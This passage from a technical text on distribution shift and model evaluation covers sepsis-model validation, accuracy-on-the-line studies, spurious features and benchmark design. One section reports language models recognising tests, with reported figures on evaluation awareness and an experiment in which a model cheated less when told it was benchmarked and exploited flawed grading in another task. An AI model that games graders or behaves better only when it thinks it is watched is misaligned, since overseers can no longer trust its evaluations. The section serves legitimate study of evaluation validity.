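The new version of Epic's model beat the old one at every site. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, were no longer too optimistic overall. But all four health systems had first adjusted the model to their own patients, so the study doesn't show how well it would perform at a new hospital without that adjustment.

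The cutoffs do not transfer between hospitals. Emory's cutoff of 37 would catch far fewer cases at Michigan, where the cutoff had to be as low as 14 to catch 60% of them. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower precision than Oregon, because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as at Oregon, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given MetroHealth a precision of roughly 50%.

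Two choices in the analysis make the results look better than they would on the ward. The study left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because the model gives no reliable score so early. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught about 42% of all cases rather than 60%. Each hospital visit also counts only once in the table, although the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues judged each score by whether sepsis began within four hours, AUROC fell to 0.75–0.86 and precision to 2–4%.

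Epic's other models vary in how well they perform outside Epic's own data. Patel and colleagues found that the model for predicting sudden deterioration did almost as well elsewhere, with a pooled AUROC of 0.79 against 0.80 in Epic's data. The end-of-life model had a pooled AUROC of 0.76, against 0.89 in Epic's data. Two of its three outside validations covered only cancer patients and gave 0.71 and 0.73, while the third, in people aged 65 and over, gave 0.82. Ranking patients by risk is probably harder when all of them are seriously ill.

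### Changes over time and changes the model causes

A random split also hides change over time. If a hospital splits five years of records at random, the test set contains cases from the same months as the training set, but the hospital will use the model on patients from later months. Patel and colleagues note that the performance of clinical prediction tools can change over time and differ between hospitals, and they call for repeated validation.

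Even regular seasonal change can make precision in deployment differ from precision on the test set. Suppose the test with 90% sensitivity and specificity detects flu, and 20% of the people tested have flu in winter but only 2% in summer. Its precision is then 69% in winter and 16% in summer. A test set drawn evenly from both seasons gives 53%, which is too low for winter and too high for summer.

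Using a model can change the data as well. A lender that refuses applicants because of a model's score never learns whether they would have repaid, so its later repayment records cover only the applicants it accepted.

In the sepsis study, the alarms could have changed the labels. A patient was counted as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a body fluid culture and antibiotics and the patient showed signs of organ damage. An alarm may prompt a doctor to order both. If the patient's organs are failing for another reason, the patient is then counted as having sepsis, and the false alarm is counted as correct. Suppose this happened to 10 of the 98 false alarms in the earlier example, where 18 of 116 alarms were correct. The measured precision would rise from 16% to 24%, although the model had not improved. Conversely, if early treatment prevents the organ damage, a correct alarm is counted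 as false.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge that such changes in behaviour may have inflated the model's accuracy. They found that the recorded sepsis rate stayed close to its historical level at every site, which makes a large effect unlikely. The sites had also already used the old version for alarms, so the new one was less of a change for staff. Any remaining effect would favour the new version, since only its scores triggered alarms during the study. Running both versions without alarms would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals depended on the alarms for patient care.

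### Language models and the recognition of tests

Benchmark prompts for language models usually state the whole task and have an answer that a program can check. People using a model at work leave out details, attach long files, change their minds halfway through a conversation and ask for things that have no single right answer. A benchmark can also lack whole types of request. The SWE-bench Verified problems described earlier, for example, all come from open-source Python projects. Reweighting can correct for a benchmark that has too many questions of one type, but not for types that are missing.

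Test and deployment data can also differ because a model can distinguish a test from ordinary use. Let $b(x,t)$ be the probability that the model behaves badly on task $x$, where $t$ is 1 if the model classifies the situation as a test and 0 otherwise. If it recognises every test, a tester can measure only the average of $b(x,1)$, while users encounter $b(x,0)$. Matching the test tasks to those in deployment would not fix this, because the test would still contain no cases with $t=0$. The test might underestimate bad behaviour if the model behaves better when it predicts that it will be graded, or overestimate it if the model behaves more recklessly when it predicts that its actions will have no real consequences.

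This has become a practical problem for Anthropic. The company reported in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 had significant awareness of being evaluated and did not always put it into words. Reading the model's written reasoning therefore won't reveal every such case.

Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, during automated behaviour tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), reports that in 43% of the test transcripts, a judge found that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, Anthropic acknowledges that this awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety, but gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changes, or in which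 direction.

That estimate matters more than the 43%. If a model recognises every test but acts the same in tests and in deployment, then $b(x,1)=b(x,0)$ and its test results remain a good guide. Anthropic asks for this consistency in its published principles for Claude.

A small experiment suggests that a model's behaviour can change greatly when the prompt says it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the forum writer peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

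The post calls these results very tentative. They come from a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and the added line was the prompt change that had seemed most telling in earlier experiments. Also, 34% may not be the rate for a model that suspects nothing. For example, if Fable 5.2 had taken 40% of the unmarked runs for tests and cheated in 7% of those, it would have cheated in 52% of the rest. We can't tell which figure is closer to the model's behaviour in use without knowing how often it suspected a test.

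peralice also gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary Terminal-Bench task with known flaws in its grading, and raised the target score so that honest work would not easily reach it. The model had hardly ever cheated in most of the purpose-built environments, but it exploited the flaws in this one.

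## Whether held-out accuracy predicts accuracy after a shift

Developers often have to choose a model before they have labelled data from the deployment distribution, so they pick the one with the best held-out accuracy. This works if the models' ranking stays the same after the shift, even if every score falls. The ranking hardly changed on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, but those shifts were small. Some larger shifts also preserve the ranking, while others scramble or reverse it.

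### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) studied a wider range of shifts. They tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large neural networks. For each model, they measured in-distribution accuracy, on held-out data from the training distribution, and out-of-distribution accuracy, on data from a different one. When they plotted the two against each other on the probit scale, the points lay close to a straight line under most of the shifts. This pattern is now known as accuracy on the line.

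| Training data | Shifted test set | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with pictures from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images with altered brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
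| YCB-Objects, computer-generated images of objects | The same objects with other lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| FMoW, satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, wildlife photos from automatic cameras | Cameras in new places, models pre-trained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam | Cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

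Changing a model's size, its settings, the length of its training or the amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. Networks trained on as little as 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images fell on the same line as those trained on all of them.

Networks pre-trained on ImageNet stayed on the usual line for CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images but followed a different line for the wildlife photos. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which would help with photos from a new wildlife camera but not with satellite images, which are always taken from directly overhead.

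### Why a line can appear

Miller and colleagues prove that a line must appear in a simple setting. There are two equally common classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$. The input $x$ has $d$ features and follows a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ answers with the sign of $\theta\cdot x$, so its accuracy is

$$\text{acc}_{\mathcal{D}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\right).$$

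The shift multiplies the standard deviation by $\gamma$ and changes the mean from $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1. Substituting these into the formula and taking $\Phi^{-1}$ gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\mathcal{D}'})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\mathcal{D}})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

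The first term is a straight line that is the same for every classifier. The second depends on how closely the classifier's weights align with the direction of the shift. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so this term is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ times $\beta/(\gamma\sigma)$. With 100,000 features, $1/\sqrt{d}$ is about 0.003, and all the classifiers lie almost exactly on the line. For example, if $\alpha=0.7$ and $\gamma=1$, a classifier with 95% accuracy falls to 87.5% and one with 90% falls to 81.5%.

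The proof requires the direction of the shift to be unrelated to what the models learned. A shift that weakens or reverses a spurious feature violates this condition, because $\Delta$ points against a feature that some models use more than others. The second term becomes large and differs between models, so the models no longer fall on a single line.

The theory also predicts that the correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy after the shift will weaken when the shift changes how the features vary together. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding two kinds of random noise to CIFAR-10 images. $R^2$ was 0.44 when the noise was independent in every pixel and 0.93 when it varied across pixels in the same pattern as the images.

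### Accuracy above the line

If accuracy on the original test set largely determines accuracy after a shift, a higher score after the shift may only mean that the model is better in general. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second model scores higher after the shift but loses 14 points, while the first loses 5.

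To separate the two effects, they define effective robustness as the amount by which a model beats the line:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\text{acc}_1(f)).$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ and $\text{acc}_2$ are the accuracies before and after the shift, and $\beta(\text{acc}_1)$ is the accuracy after the shift that the line predicts for an ordinary model. The straight-line formula given earlier predicts that a model with 80% accuracy on the original images will score 68.6% on ImageNetV2. If the model scored 70% instead, its effective robustness would be 1.4 points.

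Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including natural shifts, which involve only unmodified photographs. Most methods meant to make models robust did not raise accuracy on natural shifts beyond what held-out accuracy would predict. Robustness to artificial changes such as added noise at best weakly predicted robustness to natural shifts.

The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but the gains were inconsistent and small compared with the usual drop on ImageNetV2. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes scored 2.1 points above the line, and several trained on a billion Instagram images scored 1.5 points above it. A network trained on 300 million images from a Google collection scored 0.23 points below it.

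A model can also have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice. Some networks were trained to resist adversarial examples, images with tiny changes designed to fool a classifier. On a test that takes the worst answer among neighbouring video frames, these networks were on average 6.7 points above the line. But ResNet-50 networks trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than a ResNet-50 with ordinary training. They were above the line only because their accuracy on the unshifted frames was so low.

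### The case for relying on held-out accuracy

On an optimistic reading of these results, a held-out test set still identifies the better model, even though it overstates how well that model will do. Miller and colleagues suggested that developers could then "focus on a single metric". Taori and colleagues' results support this, since the models that scored best on ImageNet generally also did best on the shifted photographs.

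*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training algorithms, including methods designed to cope with new distributions, on seven datasets. Each dataset had data from several sources, such as photographs and sketches. When carefully tuned, ordinary training, which only minimises the average loss on the training examples, did as well as the best specialised methods.

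Both findings are puzzling if models rely heavily on spurious features. A model that relies more on such a feature should be more accurate on the original data and less accurate after the shift. Either harmful spurious features are rare, or these studies used models or test sets that could not reveal them.

### Camelyon17

Camelyon17 is a set of microscope images of tissue from several hospitals. A model has to decide whether each image contains tumour tissue, and the shifted test set comes from a hospital that supplied no training images. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, so their images look different. Miller and colleagues found no linear relationship between accuracy at the original hospitals and accuracy at the new one. Models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one.

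Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, found that part of this apparent disorder was a downward trend. They took ten networks that differed only in the random seed used in training. They then retrained only the last layer of each, with ten new seeds and for between one and ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. In nearly every group of models that shared a network, longer retraining slightly raised accuracy at the original hospitals and lowered it at the new one.

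The trend was hard to see because accuracy at the original hospitals varied little. The researchers therefore trained another 24,000 versions of the last layer, with an added penalty that pushed models trained together to rely on different features. The accuracies of these versions varied much more, which made the downward trend obvious. In some groups, accuracy at the new hospital first rose and then fell as accuracy at the original hospitals increased.

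Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such trends because their models were too similar. Different network designs often learn the same features, so testing many designs does not guarantee variety. To demonstrate the problem, the researchers plotted all ten groups on one graph, using only the ordinary models that had trained for ten passes. The points formed a vertical line because accuracy was similar at the original hospitals but varied widely at the new one. The differences between groups hid the trend within each group.

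A developer who trains a model until its held-out accuracy peaks may train it past the point where its accuracy at a new hospital is highest. The developer can check this only if they have kept the earlier versions.

However, the penalty was designed to produce unusual models, so the 24,000 versions show which combinations of accuracies are possible, not how common they are. The ordinary models show a weaker form of the trend. The experiment covers one dataset, and Teney and colleagues say they do not know how often inverse correlations occur. The trade-off is also avoidable on Camelyon17, because methods that build in more knowledge of the task exceed the best accuracy in their experiment on both test sets.

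### A feature that becomes less reliable

Teney and colleagues explain the downward trend with a small model that contains one robust kind of feature and one spurious kind. A simplified version needs only one of each. Suppose a model has to predict a number $y$, and

$$y=x+\varepsilon,\qquad s=y+n.$$

The robust feature $x$ has the same relation to $y$ everywhere, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance 1. The spurious feature $s$ is a copy of $y$ with noise $n$, whose variance $v$ depends on where the data come from. If the model predicts $(1-w)x+ws$, its mistake is $(1-w)\varepsilon-wn$, and the average squared error is

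$$(1-w)^2+w^2v.$$

Let $v$ be 0.25 in the training data. The table shows how the error changes with $w$, the weight on the spurious feature, for the training distribution and two possible shifts.

| Weight $w$ | Training distribution ($v=0.25$) | Mild shift ($v=0.5$) | Large shift ($v=4$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 2.60 |

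With enough data, training will settle on a weight of 0.8, which gives the lowest error on the training distribution. After the large shift, that model is the worst of the four. As the weight increases from 0 to 0.2, the errors before and after this shift both fall, but beyond 0.2 they move in opposite directions. Performance after the shift therefore rises and then falls, as it did on Camelyon17. A study of only models with weights below 0.2 would find a positive correlation between the two errors and miss the reversal.

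After the mild shift, the four models keep the same accuracy ranking, even though three of them use the spurious feature, which has become less reliable. The model that puts the most weight on that feature is still the most accurate.

### Noisy labels and irrelevant features

The correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy after a shift can also turn negative when no feature predicts the label only in the training data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that wrong labels combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task, can be enough to cause this. They prove a lower bound on the error of linear classifiers after a shift, under certain conditions on the noise and the nuisance features.

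A model can fit wrongly labelled training examples by using irrelevant details to distinguish them from correctly labelled ones. The weight on those details may do little harm while they hardly vary, but a shift can make them vary more.

For example, suppose a classifier's score is the sum of a useful signal, noise with standard deviation 1, and a nuisance feature multiplied by its weight. A briefly trained model has a signal of 1 and a nuisance weight of 0.2, while a longer-trained model has 1.5 for both. If the nuisance feature has a standard deviation of 0.1, their accuracies are 84% and 93%. If a shift raises that standard deviation to 2, their accuracies fall to 82% and 68%, so the briefly trained model becomes the more accurate one.

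### Benchmarks that cannot reveal shortcuts

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the test sets are also part of the problem. A benchmark meant to measure robustness to spurious features must contain a shift that makes those features harmful. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal a model's reliance on such features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. A benchmark that still shows accuracy on the line is therefore probably misspecified, meaning it does not test what it is meant to test.

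Roughly, a test is reliable only if the shift reverses the relation between the spurious feature and the label, or makes that relation much noisier (Salaudeen, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*). Colored MNIST meets this condition by reversing the relation between colour and label. In the example with two features, the large shift meets it and the mild one does not.

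Salaudeen and colleagues found that most of the leading benchmarks they checked still showed accuracy on the line. This may explain Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's result. If using a spurious feature still helps after the shift, a method that avoids the feature will look no better than ordinary training, and may look worse. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend building future benchmarks around events, such as a pandemic, that naturally change how spurious features relate to labels.

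Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) raise a similar doubt about question answering in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* They compare models' results on out-of-distribution datasets with specific shortcuts already documented in such models, and challenge the assumption that the datasets reflect the failures to expect when models are in use.

A benchmark that is misspecified for testing shortcuts can still be useful for other purposes. If a developer's model will be used with new wildlife cameras much like those in a benchmark, results on that benchmark are relevant even if the shift doesn't change how models rank. Discarding every benchmark that shows a linear trend between held-out accuracy and accuracy after the shift would also make harmful shifts seem more common than they are.

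### Subsets where the order reverses

An overall positive correlation can hide groups of examples on which the better models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a method called OODSelect to search for them. It works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data and measure their in-distribution accuracy.
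2. Record which examples in the shifted test set each model gets right.
3. Choose how many of these examples to keep.
4. Search for a subset of that size on which accuracy correlates as negatively as possible with in-distribution accuracy.

There are too many subsets to try them all, so the method gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step to lower the correlation. It adds a penalty if the weights do not sum to the chosen size.

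For each test set, the table shows the largest reported subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation measures how close the points lie to a line. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

| Shifted test set | Correlation on all examples | Share of examples in the subset (%) | Correlation on the subset | Rank correlation on the subset |
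|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital | 0.85 | 77 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments, online comments to classify as toxic or not | 0.98 | 47 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 41 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS, photographs from another collection | 0.95 | 30 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 27 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita, wildlife photos from a new place | 0.89 | 25 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
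| PACS, sketches instead of photographs and paintings | 0.81 | 6 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

All seven full test sets show accuracy on the line, so by the standard of the paper on misspecified benchmarks, they are poor tests of reliance on spurious features. Only the X-ray subset contains more than half of its test set. The paper gives that subset's correlation as −0.60 in one place and a different figure in another, but both are clearly negative.

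For Camelyon's hospital 5 and for PACS, the correlation is negative but the rank correlation is positive, so the negative correlation probably depends on a few models with extreme scores. On those subsets, a developer who chose the model with the higher in-distribution accuracy would still be right more often than not. The correlation also depends heavily on which models are included. In the full Camelyon results, with 944 models covering a wide range of accuracies, the correlation for hospital 5 was 0.80, but the rank correlation was only 0.48.

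### Whether the selection creates the pattern

Choosing test examples by how a model performed on them can by itself create a pattern in the scores. Taori and colleagues describe a simple case, ImageNet-A, whose makers kept only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Because of this selection, models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance on ImageNet-A, while among more accurate models, scores rise steeply with ImageNet accuracy.

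OODSelect searches directly for a negative correlation, so it is at greater risk of finding one that is due to chance. Suppose 100 models answer 10,000 questions by tossing coins, so their answers are unrelated to their in-distribution accuracy. On about half the questions, the models' results will still correlate slightly negatively with that accuracy by luck, with an average correlation of −0.08. If someone keeps those 5,000 questions and averages each model's results over them, most of the other noise cancels out. The selection alone then produces a correlation of about −0.98 on the chosen questions.

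Such a result would disappear with new models, because their coin tosses would come out differently. To guard against chance, Salaudeen and colleagues therefore select examples with 60% of the models, use another 20% to choose the best version of the selection, and report correlations only for the remaining 20%. In a stricter check on the X-rays, they used different families of network designs for selection and testing. The correlation became weaker, but the conclusion did not change. Random subsets, by contrast, generally kept the positive correlation.

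These checks make pure luck an unlikely explanation for the strongest results. They do not show that the size of a subset is meaningful, because most examples in it may not distinguish the models. Suppose we test two models on 100 patients. Both are right about 65 and wrong about 15. Only the stronger model is right about another 15, and only the weaker one is right about the other 5. The stronger model wins overall by 80 to 70. If we leave out the 15 patients that only the stronger model got right, the weaker one wins by 70 to 65 on the remaining 85. The weaker model is then more accurate on a subset containing 85% of the patients, even though it did better on only five of them.

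Much of the X-ray subset may consist of examples of this neutral kind. The MIT EECS figure of up to 75% of patients therefore describes average accuracy over a large group, not the share of patients for whom a better-scoring model gives a worse answer.

The cause of the reversal is also uncertain. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute it to spurious features, but wrong labels could have a similar effect. If an X-ray is wrongly labelled, a strong model that recognises the true condition will never match the label, while a weak model that is guessing will match it half the time. To show that the examples they selected were not just difficult or mislabelled, they compared them with the examples that models most often got wrong, where correlations were mostly near zero. But when nearly every model fails on the same examples, accuracy barely varies between models, so no correlation can appear. On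 the 7,500 hardest X-rays, the correlation was −0.44, so this comparison does not rule out label errors.

Some of the selected examples share features. In the wildlife photos, many show partly hidden animals or come from infrared cameras, while the excluded photos tend to show centred animals in daylight. In the X-rays, a category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs made up 68% of the subset and 61% of the full test set. That difference is too small to identify a group of patients for whom a doctor should distrust the model.

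### When the ranking carries over

Models are most likely to keep their ranking when a shift makes the same task harder without changing which features are useful, as with the rebuilt test sets and the artificial fog. They can also keep it when spurious features become only somewhat less reliable, as in the mild shift above. The ranking is likely to change when a feature that some models use more than others becomes misleading or much noisier.

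Even under a favourable shift, one model's lead over another is reliable only if it is large compared with the scatter around the line. Suppose accuracies after the shift have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the probit scale and $R^2$ is 0.995. Near 85% accuracy, models then typically lie within about 0.8 percentage points of the line. If the scatter is normal and the line predicts a one-point lead for one model over another, that model will be ahead about 80% of the time. With an $R^2$ of 0.881, as for the pre-trained wildlife models, it will be ahead only 57% of the time, little better than chance. Held-out accuracy is therefore better for ruling out weak models than for choosing among the best few.

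Teney and colleagues order the possible patterns by the size of the shift, though they call this ordering informal. Small shifts give a rising line. Larger ones can give a vertical line, no clear trend or a falling line. After an extreme shift, every model does badly. Size alone doesn't determine the pattern, because a small change in the one feature that models depend on can lower accuracy more than a large change in features they ignore.

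Held-out data from the original distribution cannot show which case applies. In the example with two features, the training distribution and all four models' scores on it are the same whether the later shift is mild or large.

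## Tests that show what a random split hides

A random split gives the training and test sets the same mix of patients, places and dates, so it can't show how well a model performs when these change. Developers can instead split the data differently, collect new data, alter the examples or score groups of examples separately. They can also check the model's performance on real cases once it is in use.

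### Splitting by patient, site or date

A grouped split puts all the examples from one source, such as a patient or hospital, in either the training set or the test set. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, advise developers to decide first what will be new to the model when it is used. A model meant for new patients needs a split by patient, and one meant for new hospitals needs a split by hospital.

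*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb et al., 2017) gives the example of an algorithm that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, two patients walk at 0.6 and 0.2, and each person has ten records. If everyone has records in both the training and test sets, the algorithm can recognise each person by speed and repeat the known diagnosis, so it is always right. It is right only about half the time on people it has never seen.

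Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, found the same effect in real recordings of brain activity. For one task, they used recordings from 49 people with Alzheimer's disease and 49 people who complained of memory problems but showed no clear impairment. They cut the recordings into two-second segments and trained the same network design with each of two kinds of split. They did the same for a network that detects epileptic seizures.

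| Task | Accuracy, segments split at random (%) | Accuracy, split by person (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 99.8 | 53.0 |
| Seizures | 79.1 | 65.1 |

The Alzheimer's network did no better than chance on new people. The seizure network's performance fell less, because each person had segments with and without seizures, so the network could not classify a segment just by recognising the person. Of 63 published studies that used deep learning on such recordings, only 17 clearly avoided this error.

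Splitting by group sometimes barely changes the score. *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* (2026) compares 30 random splits of 2,048 image patches with 30 splits that kept each scene's patches together. The average AUROC was 0.913 for the random splits and 0.903 for the grouped ones. By contrast, *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks* (2026) reports that some models look useful under a random split but do worse in new schools or courses than a rule that always predicts the average.

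For data that change over time, the equivalent is to train on earlier examples and test on later ones. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) compared this with random splits of the same size on eight industrial datasets covering subjects such as loan defaults and delivery times. Performance was generally worse on the later data, and the gaps between methods changed. XGBoost, a popular decision-tree method, lost some of its lead over neural networks on six of the eight datasets. A company that chose XGBoost because of its lead on a random split could gain less than it expected.

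A grouped split can reveal only differences between the groups in the data. For example, it would not expose a network that relies on chest tubes, because that shortcut works at other hospitals too. The patients in the Alzheimer's study were on average ten years older than the comparison group, so even a split by person could not have exposed a network that estimated age.

These splits also need records of where and when each example was collected. Rubachev and colleagues examined 100 commonly used datasets and found 53 that might change over time, but only 15 with usable dates. Grouping also makes the estimate less precise. The 98 people in the Alzheimer's study supplied about 14,700 segments. By Hoeffding's inequality, the margin of error would be 1.1 percentage points if all the segments were independent, but it is about 14 points if only the people are. Repeating the split many times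 does not add new patients, as Baygin and colleagues point out.

### New and private test sets

Freshly collected examples can expose contamination and adaptive overfitting, because neither the model nor its developers have seen them. But *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that 38.2% reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams. Reused material can also be a poor sample of the task. For example, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

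New examples collected by the same procedure as the original data will probably contain the same spurious features, and they are expensive to label. The examples will stay useful for longer if the organiser keeps them private and runs the models itself, but then outsiders cannot check the labels. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the organiser has to send the questions to the developer.

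A private test set becomes less reliable as developers reuse it, at a rate that depends on its size and how they use the scores. Suppose a developer submits 20 models, each with a true accuracy of 80%, to a test of 1,000 examples. If the models make mistakes independently, the best score will average about 82.4%. With 100 models it will average about 83.2%, although none is better than the others. With 10,000 test examples, the best score among 100 models would be only about one percentage point too high. Real models make similar mistakes, which reduces this inflation, but tuning in response to each score can increase it. Publishing only clear improvements, as the Ladder does, keeps the test set reliable for longer.

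A test set collected under new conditions can also lose its value. Once developers tune their models on photographs from a new country, a high score shows that the models work in that country, but it is no longer good evidence that they work in countries the developers haven't considered.

### Changing one feature and keeping the label

To test whether a model relies on a particular feature, a developer can change that feature without changing the correct answer. For example, they can reverse the colours in Colored MNIST, or cut a cow out of a photograph of a pasture and paste it into one of a beach. If the model's answer changes from "cow" to "camel", something in the edited image other than the cow caused the change.

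Comparing the two answers for each image gives more information than comparing overall accuracy. Let $h$ be the share of images that the model gets right before the change and wrong after it, and $r$ the share it gets wrong before and right after. Let $w$ be the share for which it gives two different wrong answers. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, use these shares to write

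$$\text{drop in accuracy}=h-r,\qquad \text{share of answers that change}=h+r+w.$$

Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 78% when the test images are edited. The edit may have turned 2% of the model's answers from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, or 12% from right to wrong and 10% from wrong to right. In the second case, at least 22% of its answers depend on the edit. Measuring the share of changed answers doesn't require labels, as long as the edit does not alter the correct answer.

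The edit itself can cause a model to fail, for example by leaving a visible outline around the cow. Pasting the cow onto another pasture as well helps check for this. If the model fails there too, the editing is probably the cause. A model can also pass the test and still use the background. If the model associates both grass and fences with cows, removing only the grass may not change its answer.

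The main limitation is that someone has to guess which feature to change. A test that varies colour would not reveal that a classifier labels an empty bird feeder as a hummingbird.

Testing with real cameras is slower than editing images digitally, but digital edits can help developers choose which images to photograph. Wei and colleagues ranked images that 44 classifiers had originally got right by how well the classifiers coped with digital distortions. They then compared the ranking with the classifiers' failures on photographs of the images on screens and in print. Under mild conditions, the riskiest 20% of images contained 67% of the failures on screen and 45% of those in print, compared with the 20% expected from a random choice. Ranking by the classifier's confidence in the original image found 58% and 36%. Testing only the riskiest 20% from the digital ranking would therefore save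 effort but miss more than half of the failures in print.

### Accuracy for the worst group

A developer who has guessed the feature can also look for its effects in existing data, usually by dividing the test set by label and feature, measuring accuracy in each group, and reporting the lowest figure, called worst-group accuracy. For the classifier that tells cows from camels by the ground, the groups are cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. If 5% of the photographs show cows on sand or camels on grass, the classifier's overall accuracy is 95%, but its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

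Measuring worst-group accuracy requires a record of the feature that defines the groups for each test example, and enough examples in the smallest group. In a test set of 10,000 photographs, the 5% with unusual pairings might include 250 cows on sand, which gives a margin of about 8.6 points. The lowest of many group scores also tends to be too low by chance. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of 20 groups and every group has 50 examples, its lowest measured accuracy will average about 69%.

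If the developer groups the photographs by ground but the classifier relies on fences, the classifier may score well on every group. The method also cannot measure performance on a combination that is missing from the test set.

### Benchmarks that disagree

Researchers use worst-group accuracy to compare training methods meant to reduce reliance on spurious features. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the result depends heavily on the benchmark. Two of the benchmarks are Waterbirds, which shows land and water birds against backgrounds that usually match the type of bird, and NICO++, which shows objects in different contexts. In published results for 22 methods, the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, and worst-group accuracies on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated across all the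 methods.

Bell and colleagues propose that a valid benchmark should meet three conditions:

1. Ordinary training produces clearly different accuracies in different groups.
2. The benchmark gives different scores to different methods.
3. It ranks methods much as other benchmarks with a similar kind of difficulty do.

To compare the kinds of difficulty, they train one model in the ordinary way and another with extra weight on examples from small groups. The extra weight makes it less profitable to rely on the spurious feature. They then calculate

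$$K=\log\frac{\Pr[\text{correct labels in the worst group}\mid\text{reweighted model}]}{\Pr[\text{correct labels in the worst group}\mid\text{ordinary model}]}.$$

A high $K$ means the reweighted model predicts the worst group's labels much better, so the spurious feature accounts for much of the task's difficulty. The table's two middle columns give standard deviations in percentage points. The last column shows how strongly a benchmark's agreement with others falls as the difference in $K$ grows, so a higher figure is better.

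| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread between groups, ordinary training | Spread between methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
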